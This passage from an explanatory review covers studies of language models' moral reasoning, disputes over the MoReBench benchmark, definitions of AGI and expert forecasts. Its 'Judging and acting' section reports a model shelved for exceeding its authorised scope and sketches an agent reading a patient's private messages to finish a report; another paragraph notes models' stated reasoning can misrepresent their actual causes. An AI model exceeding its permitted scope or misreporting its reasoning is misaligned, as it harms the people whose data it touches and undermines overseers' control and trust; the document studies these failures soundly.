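Irrelevant emotional material can have a similar effect. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added such material to moral cases in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*. According to Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, this shifted models' judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity. Shaw and colleagues reviewed these distractors by hand but acknowledge that what counts as morally irrelevant is subjective. They used three English-language benchmarks and did not vary the strength or number of the distractors.

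People's moods can also affect their judgements, so such a shift alone does not show that models fall below human level. Cheung and her colleagues provide better evidence of a shortfall because they tested people on the same changes of wording, and people's answers stayed fairly stable.

### Agreement with people's verdicts

Researchers often report how closely models' moral ratings correlate with people's, but a high correlation can hide a lot of disagreement. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two ChatGPT models' ratings of 60 situations with the ratings 940 people had given. The correlation was high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from the human average in 52 of the 60 situations.

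This is possible because correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If *h* is the human rating of each act and the model's rating is

*m* = *a* + *bh*, with *b* > 0

the correlation is a perfect 1, whatever *a* and *b* are. Suppose people give three acts 3, 5 and 7 out of 10, and the model gives them 1, 5 and 9. It ranks them correctly but exaggerates the differences. The ChatGPT models did something like this, rating good acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse. That would matter to anyone who used a model to decide how severe a punishment should be.

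An average also hides disagreement among people. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected detailed real-life dilemmas with people's verdicts and reasons. Models agreed with people where most people agreed with one another. Where people were divided, the models failed to reflect the range of opinion and relied on a narrower set of values. Prompting the models to consider more values reduced the gap substantially.

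Good judgement may not require a model to reproduce the range of opinion. The nurse has to give the daughter one answer, and nobody would think less of her judgement because it didn't match a survey. But a model that millions of people consult has more influence than one nurse. If it kept recommending the majority's view on contested questions, users would hear less of the case for other views, and those are probably the questions on which they most want advice.

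The tests above all use written cases. EgoNormia, a 2025 benchmark by Rezaei and colleagues, uses video filmed from the point of view of a person in the scene and asks what that person should do. Zhu and Lazar report that the best models that could process video performed far worse than humans. Part of that gap may come from failing to see what is happening rather than failing to understand the norm. The distinction would matter little in practice for a machine at a bedside, which could not respond to the daughter's distress without noticing it.

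### Moral language and moral choices

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) suspect that models have learned to sound morally mature. They used psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of six stages of moral reasoning. People think about punishment and their own interests at stages 1 and 2, appeal to others' expectations and to rules at stages 3 and 4, and appeal to abstract principles at stages 5 and 6. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife.

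Kasat and colleagues gave this and five other dilemmas to 13 models, with three kinds of prompt. They then used language models to assign a stage to each of more than 600 responses.

| Stage | Models' responses | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

The models' stages hardly varied between dilemmas. Even Ministral 8B, a small model, averaged above stage 5. Some models also gave lofty principles to justify choices that fitted stage 3 or 4 better. This gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, two large models trained to reason. Kasat and colleagues call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism".

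Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A model can use the same stage of reasoning for every dilemma and still give different answers, and a thoughtful person might appeal to principles in all six. Reasoning differently from most adults is also not a fault if the reasoning is good. Kasat and colleagues themselves point out that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers reward in training, so the high scores may reflect only a shared vocabulary.

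The mismatch between justification and choice would be more damaging, since a justification that supports a different choice cannot be the model's reason for the one it made. But it is doubtful that a choice belongs to a stage at all. Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, not their choices, and someone can refuse to steal the drug out of fear of prison or out of respect for everyone's rights. Choices and justifications were also strongly associated across all 13 models (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the mismatch was far from universal.

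A more general reason for doubt is that the steps a model writes out before answering can misrepresent what caused its answer. Kasat and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and others that found this. People also misreport their reasons, so for both, varying the details of a case is a better test of what caused a judgement than asking for an explanation.

### The dispute over MoReBench

MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that benchmarks define moral competence differently and so lead to different conclusions about the same technology. A dispute over one benchmark shows how much these conclusions depend on the task researchers set.

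*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), who helped create the benchmark, wanted to know whether models' decisions reflect coherent moral reasoning or only surface compliance. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote a rubric of roughly 10 to 30 weighted criteria for a good analysis. In the nurse's case, an answer might earn points for recognising that nobody knows whether the man will live until morning, and lose points for promising the daughter that he will. A language model then checks the answer against each criterion. Strong models earned only about 60 to 75 per cent.

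Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar think this result underrates the models. They divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits. An answer can be good without mentioning twenty separate points, and a nurse who recited them all would not help the daughter. Because the philosophers had written marking schemes and the models had written advice, Zhu and Lazar asked models to write marking schemes too, for 100 of the dilemmas, and checked how many of the philosophers' points appeared in them.

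| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's marking scheme | Score for the model's open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The first three are large commercial models, and the other four are small enough to run on a good home computer. On average, the large models' open answers scored about 15 points higher than the small models', but the share of the philosophers' points captured by their marking schemes was only about three percentage points higher. LLaMA 3.1 8B's marking schemes captured more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

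If listing considerations required good moral judgement, the difference would probably be larger. The task seems mainly to measure whether a model can recall the considerations that people usually raise about cases of this kind, and small models are trained on enough text to do that. Zhu and Lazar say that writing a marking scheme demonstrates a model's knowledge, while an open answer requires it to organise that knowledge. They still infer that models can weigh considerations, but a list can contain all the right considerations without showing which should prevail.

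A long list also has an advantage, because it is more likely to include a philosopher's point by luck and isn't penalised for irrelevant ones. In another sample of 100 cases, the philosophers wrote about 23 criteria per case, Claude Opus 4.6 about 28 and GPT-5.4 about 36. Length can't explain everything, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists were about as long as the philosophers' and still included 83.6 per cent of their points. The two columns of the table are also not quite comparable, because the checker looked for the underlying moral point in the marking schemes but required open answers to meet each criterion as the philosopher had worded it.

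Zhu and Lazar also counted the considerations that appeared only in the models' marking schemes or only in the philosophers'. Across 11 models and 100 cases, the models had 5,748 and the philosophers had 2,542. This result is more impressive because the philosophers seemed to have most to add in these cases. Yet about four-fifths of the models' surplus concerned practical wisdom, framing or humility about what anyone can know, and much of it was general advice, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The philosophers had slightly more unique considerations about consequences, harms and benefits, 917 against 878.

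In one case, a journalist must decide whether to write about a much-loved band after credible allegations against its singer. GPT-5.4's marking scheme included consulting an editor and noticing that a lifelong fan might be biased. The philosopher's included that the other band members might be blameless and that someone else might write the article anyway. All four points are sensible, but the philosopher's are more closely tied to what would happen in this case, while the advice to consult an editor would fit almost any dilemma in journalism.

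Zhu and Lazar's strongest objection is that many of MoReBench's criteria are too narrow. The philosophers who wrote them were told to write criteria that most good answers would meet. But in a case about refusing medication, one criterion requires the answer to say that refusing "leaves your therapist with an unclear path forward", which a good answer could leave out. GPT-5.4 identified and rewrote such criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The rewriting altered 44 per cent of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

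This shows that the original scores are a poor measure of how far models fall short. But the new scores may be too high. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 after the rewriting, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 89.9. The small model probably doesn't analyse moral dilemmas as well as a leading one; more likely, the broader criteria are so easy to meet that they no longer separate good analyses from ordinary ones. Judgement often depends on narrow details, such as the daughter asking twice whether her father would know she was there, and criteria that any reasonable answer would meet tend to leave such details out.

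Nobody gave philosophers the open-ended task, so, as Zhu and Lazar acknowledge, a figure of 60 per cent could be below, at or above human level. It would also help to know what share of one philosopher's points appear in another's marking scheme for the same case. If that share were 70 per cent, the models' figures would look excellent.

There is therefore good evidence that models can identify which considerations bear on a written dilemma, but little evidence about how well they weigh them. Researchers could learn more about the weighing by comparing how much weight models and philosophers give the same considerations. A better test would keep the considerations fixed and vary their strength. For example, as the man's chance of dying that night rises from 5 to 90 per cent, a model's advice to his daughter should at some point change from going home to staying.

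### Moral concepts inside models

Experiments on a model's internal activity can address the suspicion that its moral talk is only talk. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers feed a model short descriptions of moral situations and derive a vector for each concern, meaning a direction in the model's internal activity. In a simple version of this method, the vector for care is

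*v* = (average activity for cases about care) − (average activity for other cases)

When a new case produces activity that points in the direction of *v*, the model represents the case as being about care. The five vectors don't have to be completely separate. In brain scans of people, different moral concerns activate overlapping areas, though researchers can still tell the patterns apart.

A pattern like this might exist without affecting the answer. To test whether it has an effect, researchers can switch off parts of the network and see what changes, as they did in the experiments on verb agreement. Kasat and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Schacht and Lanquillon used this method to identify groups of artificial neurons specialised for different moral foundations. This is some evidence that models use moral categories to reach an answer, rather than adding moral vocabulary afterwards.

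But a model could distinguish care from loyalty perfectly and still weigh them wrongly. The vector might also respond to a proxy, such as harsh words, rather than to the moral concern itself. Researchers could investigate such faults by examining what happens inside a model when an irrelevant sad story changes its verdict. If the story activated the vector for care, that would help explain the mistake.

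### Judging and acting

Whoever writes a moral dilemma has already done part of the judging by selecting the facts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise earlier research for relying too heavily on such ready-made cases. Zhu and Lazar say that models in their study performed at a human level or better under favourable conditions, but that irrelevant factors could also shift the models' judgements. The hospice nurse has no written case to work from, so she has to notice for herself that the daughter's question is a moral problem while also thinking about the man's pain relief.

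The same difficulty applies to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment, meaning that developers cannot yet give them a consistent set of values to act on. It proposes measuring competence before anyone decides which values an agent should have. The measure would use structural conditions instead of comparison with people, which avoids treating human opinion as the correct answer. Passing such a test would not be enough, because an agent could be perfectly consistent and still have terrible values.

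Someone can also judge correctly and act badly. People break promises they know they should keep, usually because they want something else more. A model has no obvious equivalent of temptation, but developers reward agents for finishing tasks, which can favour conduct the same model would condemn in a written case. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. The model may have misunderstood its limits, or understood them and exceeded them anyway. High scores on written dilemmas would not rule out either failure.

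Researchers could measure the gap between a model's moral judgements and its actions. They would first ask a model whether an agent may, for example, read a patient's private messages to finish a report sooner. Later they would ask the same model to write the report in a simulated hospital, with access to the messages and no mention of ethics. If the model said that reading them was wrong and then read them, better moral reasoning would not solve the problem. If it read them but said this was wrong as soon as someone pointed it out, it would more likely have failed to notice a moral question.

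## Which human abilities artificial general intelligence requires

A system that gives the nurse good advice but reads a patient's private messages to finish a report sooner has a serious fault. Whether the fault keeps it from being AGI depends on the definition.

Some definitions make no mention of people. If general intelligence were the power to compute anything computable, then, as Dietrich and colleagues point out, a laptop would have it. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, reviews other definitions, including a measure that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. They score an agent *π* by

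*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum covers every computable environment *μ*. *V* is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so simple environments count most. Nobody can calculate *K* in general, and the score gives no special weight to anything people do. Definitions that compare machines with people are more useful for deciding whether a machine has matched human abilities.

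### Five standards

Chen and colleagues require an artificial general intelligence to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. These include tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, and presumably moral judgement, but not movement. Because the requirement is "almost all", a system can fail at some of these tasks and still qualify.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. To make this definition measurable, the paper adapts ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability is worth ten percentage points, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

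GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics and all ten for reading and writing, nine for general knowledge, seven for reasoning about new problems and six for hearing. It earned four each for vision, working memory and retrieving what it knew, three for speed, and none for storing new long-term memories. Both models are now old. People grade the systems by hand, so another grader might give different scores.

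Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its performance. A total score can hide such a weakness. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories, where it scored zero, would total 90 per cent, yet it could not remember tomorrow what someone told it tonight. If the weakest ability set the total, GPT-5 would score zero. The paper therefore recommends publishing the scores for all ten abilities.

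The psychologist Kevin McGrew's version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six of them: smell, touch, the sense of movement, physical coordination, speed of movement, and knowledge of a particular field. A system could therefore meet their definition of AGI while knowing no more about nursing than an educated layperson. The definition doesn't list moral judgement separately. The closest abilities it includes are working out what others think, recognising emotions in faces, and a form of empathy that falls under common sense, which is worth two points out of 100.

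*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the definition for leaving unclear whether good answers to prompts are enough. If they are, a system could qualify without noticing on its own that a patient's condition had worsened.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future, uses a more demanding definition for work that is not mainly physical. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

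AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses the term "high-level machine intelligence". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition includes physical tasks but excludes any aspect of a task for which being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as "being accepted as a jury member".

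The most demanding standard requires AGI to emulate a person almost completely. Few researchers define AGI this way, but Landgrebe and Smith's argument fits this standard best.

| Definition | Unstated knowledge | Bodily skill | Moral performance | Moral competence | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all cognitive tasks (Chen and colleagues) | Most of it | No | Mostly | No | No |
| Abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Common sense, not specialist knowledge | No | Not as a separate ability | No | No |
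| Better than top professionals at non-physical work (Forecasting Research Institute) | Yes, at expert level | No | Where the job involves it, with some failures allowed | No | No |
| Every task (Grace and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, except where being human is itself an advantage | No | No |
| Near-complete emulation of a person | Yes | Yes, if it has a body | Yes, with human mistakes | Yes | Disputed |

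"No" means only that the definition does not include the ability. A machine might still need that ability to do the tasks.

These standards treat the hospice nurse's job very differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition may not cover it at all, because nursing is largely physical work, though it would cover the hospice's social worker and manager. The AI Impacts definition covers everything she does, including her grip on the man's arm, except where being human is itself an advantage. That exception could be large. If the daughter wants to hear the news from someone who can grieve, a defender of machine intelligence could exclude the whole conversation on the same grounds as jury service, even though a critic could call it the central part of the job.

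### Which arguments defeat which definitions

If a definition requires AI to do every task a person can, a single exception is enough for AI to fall short of it. Lucas and Penrose argued that for any program there is a statement of arithmetic that a person can prove and the program cannot. If they were right, no program could do every task or fully emulate a mathematician. AI could still meet the definitions in the first three rows, because hardly anyone's education or job depends on proving such statements. It could also meet those three if no robot could ever learn the nurse's grip, since they leave out physical skill.

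Arguments about what communities know have more serious consequences for these definitions. For example, part of a physicist's job is deciding which papers to ignore, which is not a physical task. Collins suspects that a machine could not learn to do this without growing up among people. If he is right, a machine without that upbringing would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's standard in any occupation where such knowledge affects more than a tenth of the tasks. It might still pass most of the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, because much of an educated adult's general knowledge is in print.

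Landgrebe and Smith accept that computers can run partial models of complex systems, such as language models that produce mostly correct syntax, but they deny that anyone can model such a system's total behaviour. If they are right, near-complete emulation cannot be achieved. To rule out artificial general intelligence under the other definitions, they would also have to show that no combination of partial models could do the tasks those definitions require.

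If the theorem by van Rooij and her colleagues were sound, it would apply most widely, because it is about behaving even slightly more like a person than chance would allow. No one could then train a machine on human behaviour to meet any of the five standards in a practical amount of time, though a machine built in some other way might still meet them.

Searle's argument about understanding and Véliz's about moral agency would not undermine the first four definitions, since all four are about what a machine can do. To challenge those definitions, a critic must also claim that a machine without understanding or feeling will eventually perform worse. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, make such a claim about achievements such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. They think these require language, invention, complex inference, a body and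 self-awareness, and that chatbots lack a body and apparently lack self-awareness. But most well-educated adults never write a symphony, so a machine that couldn't write one could still match them.

### Moral judgement in professional work

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition does not mention ethics. It would still require moral performance if people cannot do professional work well without it.

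Medicine offers the best case for separating the two. Suppose a treatment has a chance *p* of helping a patient, *b* is how much good it does if it helps, and *h* is how much harm it does if it doesn't. On a simple view, it is worth trying when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, which is the same as

*p* > *h*/(*b* + *h*)

A machine could estimate a treatment's chance of helping, and leave the patient to judge whether the benefit is worth the suffering. A patient who minds the harm as much as he values the benefit should accept the treatment only if its chance of helping is above 50 per cent. For a patient who values the benefit four times as much as he minds the harm, the threshold is 20 per cent. An estimate of 30 per cent would therefore lead these two patients to different decisions.

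That division of labour works only after someone has set up the choice. A doctor has to decide which treatments to mention, whether a frightened patient has understood, and whether his daughter's distress counts as a harm. One doctor can do this worse than another who has identical estimates, and patients would not call the worse one an excellent doctor.

Legal work varies more in how much moral judgement it requires. A program can find relevant cases without making moral judgements, but a judge who decides whether someone took reasonable care, or whether a punishment is proportionate, applies standards that are partly moral. Bakshi, who works at a law firm, distinguishes a participant in a legal order, who can have obligations, from an instrument that others use. A program could draft better contracts than most lawyers without being able to make a binding promise. The Forecasting Research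 Institute's standard would require a program to be able to draft the contracts, but not to make binding promises.

In management, a moral decision can look like a technical one. A scheduling program might calculate that a hospice could employ one fewer nurse at night without any rise in recorded incidents. But the hospice's records don't include families who arrived too late because nobody had time to telephone them. A good manager would ask about those families before accepting the saving.

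Employers can separate many calculations from moral judgement, but professionals still need that judgement to notice which calculation to make. A system in the top tenth of every non-physical occupation would therefore need a good deal of moral performance, though not necessarily moral competence or responsibility. How much it would need depends on who ranks the professionals, since a callous system could come near the top if employers counted only cases closed and money saved.

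### Forecasts and their definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, using its definition of AGI. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, also gave an 80 per cent chance, and their median estimate for the year was 2047.

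People often quote the year 2050 without the condition. Treating the medians as one person's view, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about

0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent

and by 2065 it is 60 per cent. An even chance therefore comes somewhere between those years.

AI Impacts asked researchers in December 2024 about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their aggregate forecast was a 50 per cent chance of such machines by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The analysis covered 1,580 people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. About one in ten of those invited replied.

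The same survey gave a later date, 2098, for the automation of every occupation. This is odd, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues found a gap of about 70 years between the two forecasts in 2023 and could not explain it. They suggest that the wording or order of the questions may be responsible, since respondents first had to think of a job that machines would be among the last to do, and then gave a date for all jobs. Someone who had just pictured a nurse or a judge might have chosen a later date. People may also think of a job as more than a list of tasks, and include noticing mistakes and answering for them.

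Other differences in wording also affect the forecasts. In 2023, respondents asked for the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by each of several years put it 34 years away. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of a median. Its example, which combines the questions about tasks and occupations, gives a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and 80 per cent by 2103.

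Forecasts usually put AGI sooner when they use a definition that is easier to meet. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it an even chance of arriving by 2034. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll by Cybernews. The poll used an easier definition, a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including some it was not trained for. Of the 103 researchers polled, 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed and 3.9 per cent said nobody could build it. A poll that small shows little about the field as a whole.

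Definitions cannot explain all the differences. AI Impacts includes every physical task, which the Forecasting Research Institute leaves out, yet AI Impacts' date is eight years earlier. The two organisations surveyed different people at different times, and one of them asked when a panel would *agree* that AGI exists. The results may also depend on who chose to respond or could be reached. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about AI, while AI Impacts thinks it reached too few researchers at the leading companies.

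These forecasts are not direct evidence that machines can acquire the disputed abilities. Anyone who gives a date for machines doing every task has assumed either that machines can learn the nurse's grip and tact, or that these are advantages of being human, which the question set aside. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel left a 20 per cent chance of no agreement before 2100. That figure could include doubts about unstated knowledge, but it also covers doubts about cost, wars and regulation. Neither question covers moral competence or experience, so someone who is certain that no machine will ever feel anything could give the same dates as a functionalist.

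### "Not fully human" and "not dangerous"

Landgrebe and Smith, whose book is subtitled *AI without Fear*, dismiss as hyperbole the idea that people are building the tools of their own destruction. Denning also thinks machines will never reach human-level intelligence, but he expects networks of AI agents to cause severe problems. He considers this a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines, according to *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*.

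Landgrebe and Smith's reasoning holds for one kind of danger, a machine that takes power from people and keeps it. Such a machine would have to deal with opponents who kept changing their plans, so the takeover would not happen if nobody could build a machine that adapts this well. But a machine can do great harm without adapting to everything, and without being able to understand a joke or comfort someone. Hendrycks and colleagues list several dangerous types of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic virus and one that can attack power grids and banks.

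An AI system can be dangerous because it lacks a human ability. Denning argues that machines cannot read the unstated context behind human instructions, so people may be unable to align them reliably with human goals. A capable system that misses this context can do more damage than a weak one.

Copying also makes mistakes worse, because one fault can affect every copy. Suppose 1,000 hospices each rely on a different nurse to set one patient's painkiller pump. If each nurse has an independent 1 per cent chance of error each night, about ten patients will be at risk on a typical night. If the hospices all use the same program instead, and it has a 1 per cent chance of a shared fault each night, the average is still ten patients a night, but the fault will put all 1,000 at risk on about one night in a hundred.

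MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (June 2026) reported the judgements of 272 specialists in AI risk. They thought that, on current trends, 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With reasonable precautions, the number fell to five. "Catastrophe" covered a million deaths but also losses above $100 billion, a much lower threshold. The risks overlap, and the estimates are opinions. Several of the risks the experts considered most severe, such as cyberattacks and convincing false information, do not require a machine to match the full range of human abilities.

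Proving that no machine could feel remorse would not justify relaxing controls on machines that write computer viruses. Critics who think AGI is impossible can still support strict regulation, and Denning's warnings suggest they should.

### Complementing people

Dietrich and colleagues think copying human intelligence is the wrong goal. "Humans are not in short supply", they write, and people have failed for generations to solve many ethical, social and political problems. A machine that thought exactly as people do might also fail to solve them.

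Dietrich and colleagues also object on moral grounds to building a machine with a humanlike psychology, because it could suffer and would probably fear death. Building one out of curiosity would be like having a baby out of boredom, and building one to do unpleasant work would be making a slave. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects this worry because she assumes that AI systems will not be conscious. Dietrich and colleagues reply that nobody can rule consciousness out in advance. Their objection is strongest against near-complete emulation and much weaker against a system that merely passes an educated adult's tests, unless passing them turns out to require feelings.

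The paper proposes building AI that works with people and makes up for their weaknesses. Such a system would recognise when it could not solve a problem alone, and would understand people well enough to ask the right one for help. Dietrich and colleagues expect any feasible AGI to be a combination of people and machines. On that view, the machine would not need hands, the experience of pain or responsibility, because the nurse would supply them. The machine could remember every conversation with the family and tell the nurse that the daughter had asked the same question twice.

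This goal requires more of the disputed abilities than it seems to. To be a colleague rather than a tool that only answers questions, a machine has to know when to speak, what the nurse already knows, and when a reminder would upset the family. Much of that is unstated knowledge, and some of it is moral judgement. The partnership also might not last. If the machine's advice became reliable enough, a hospice short of money might keep the machine and employ fewer nurses, whatever the machine's designers intended.

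Experts expect AI to improve some human abilities and weaken others. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 58.3 per cent of experts thought AI would make people in the United States better at making difficult decisions over the next 20 years, compared with 36.9 per cent of the public. But 68.4 per cent of the experts expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.
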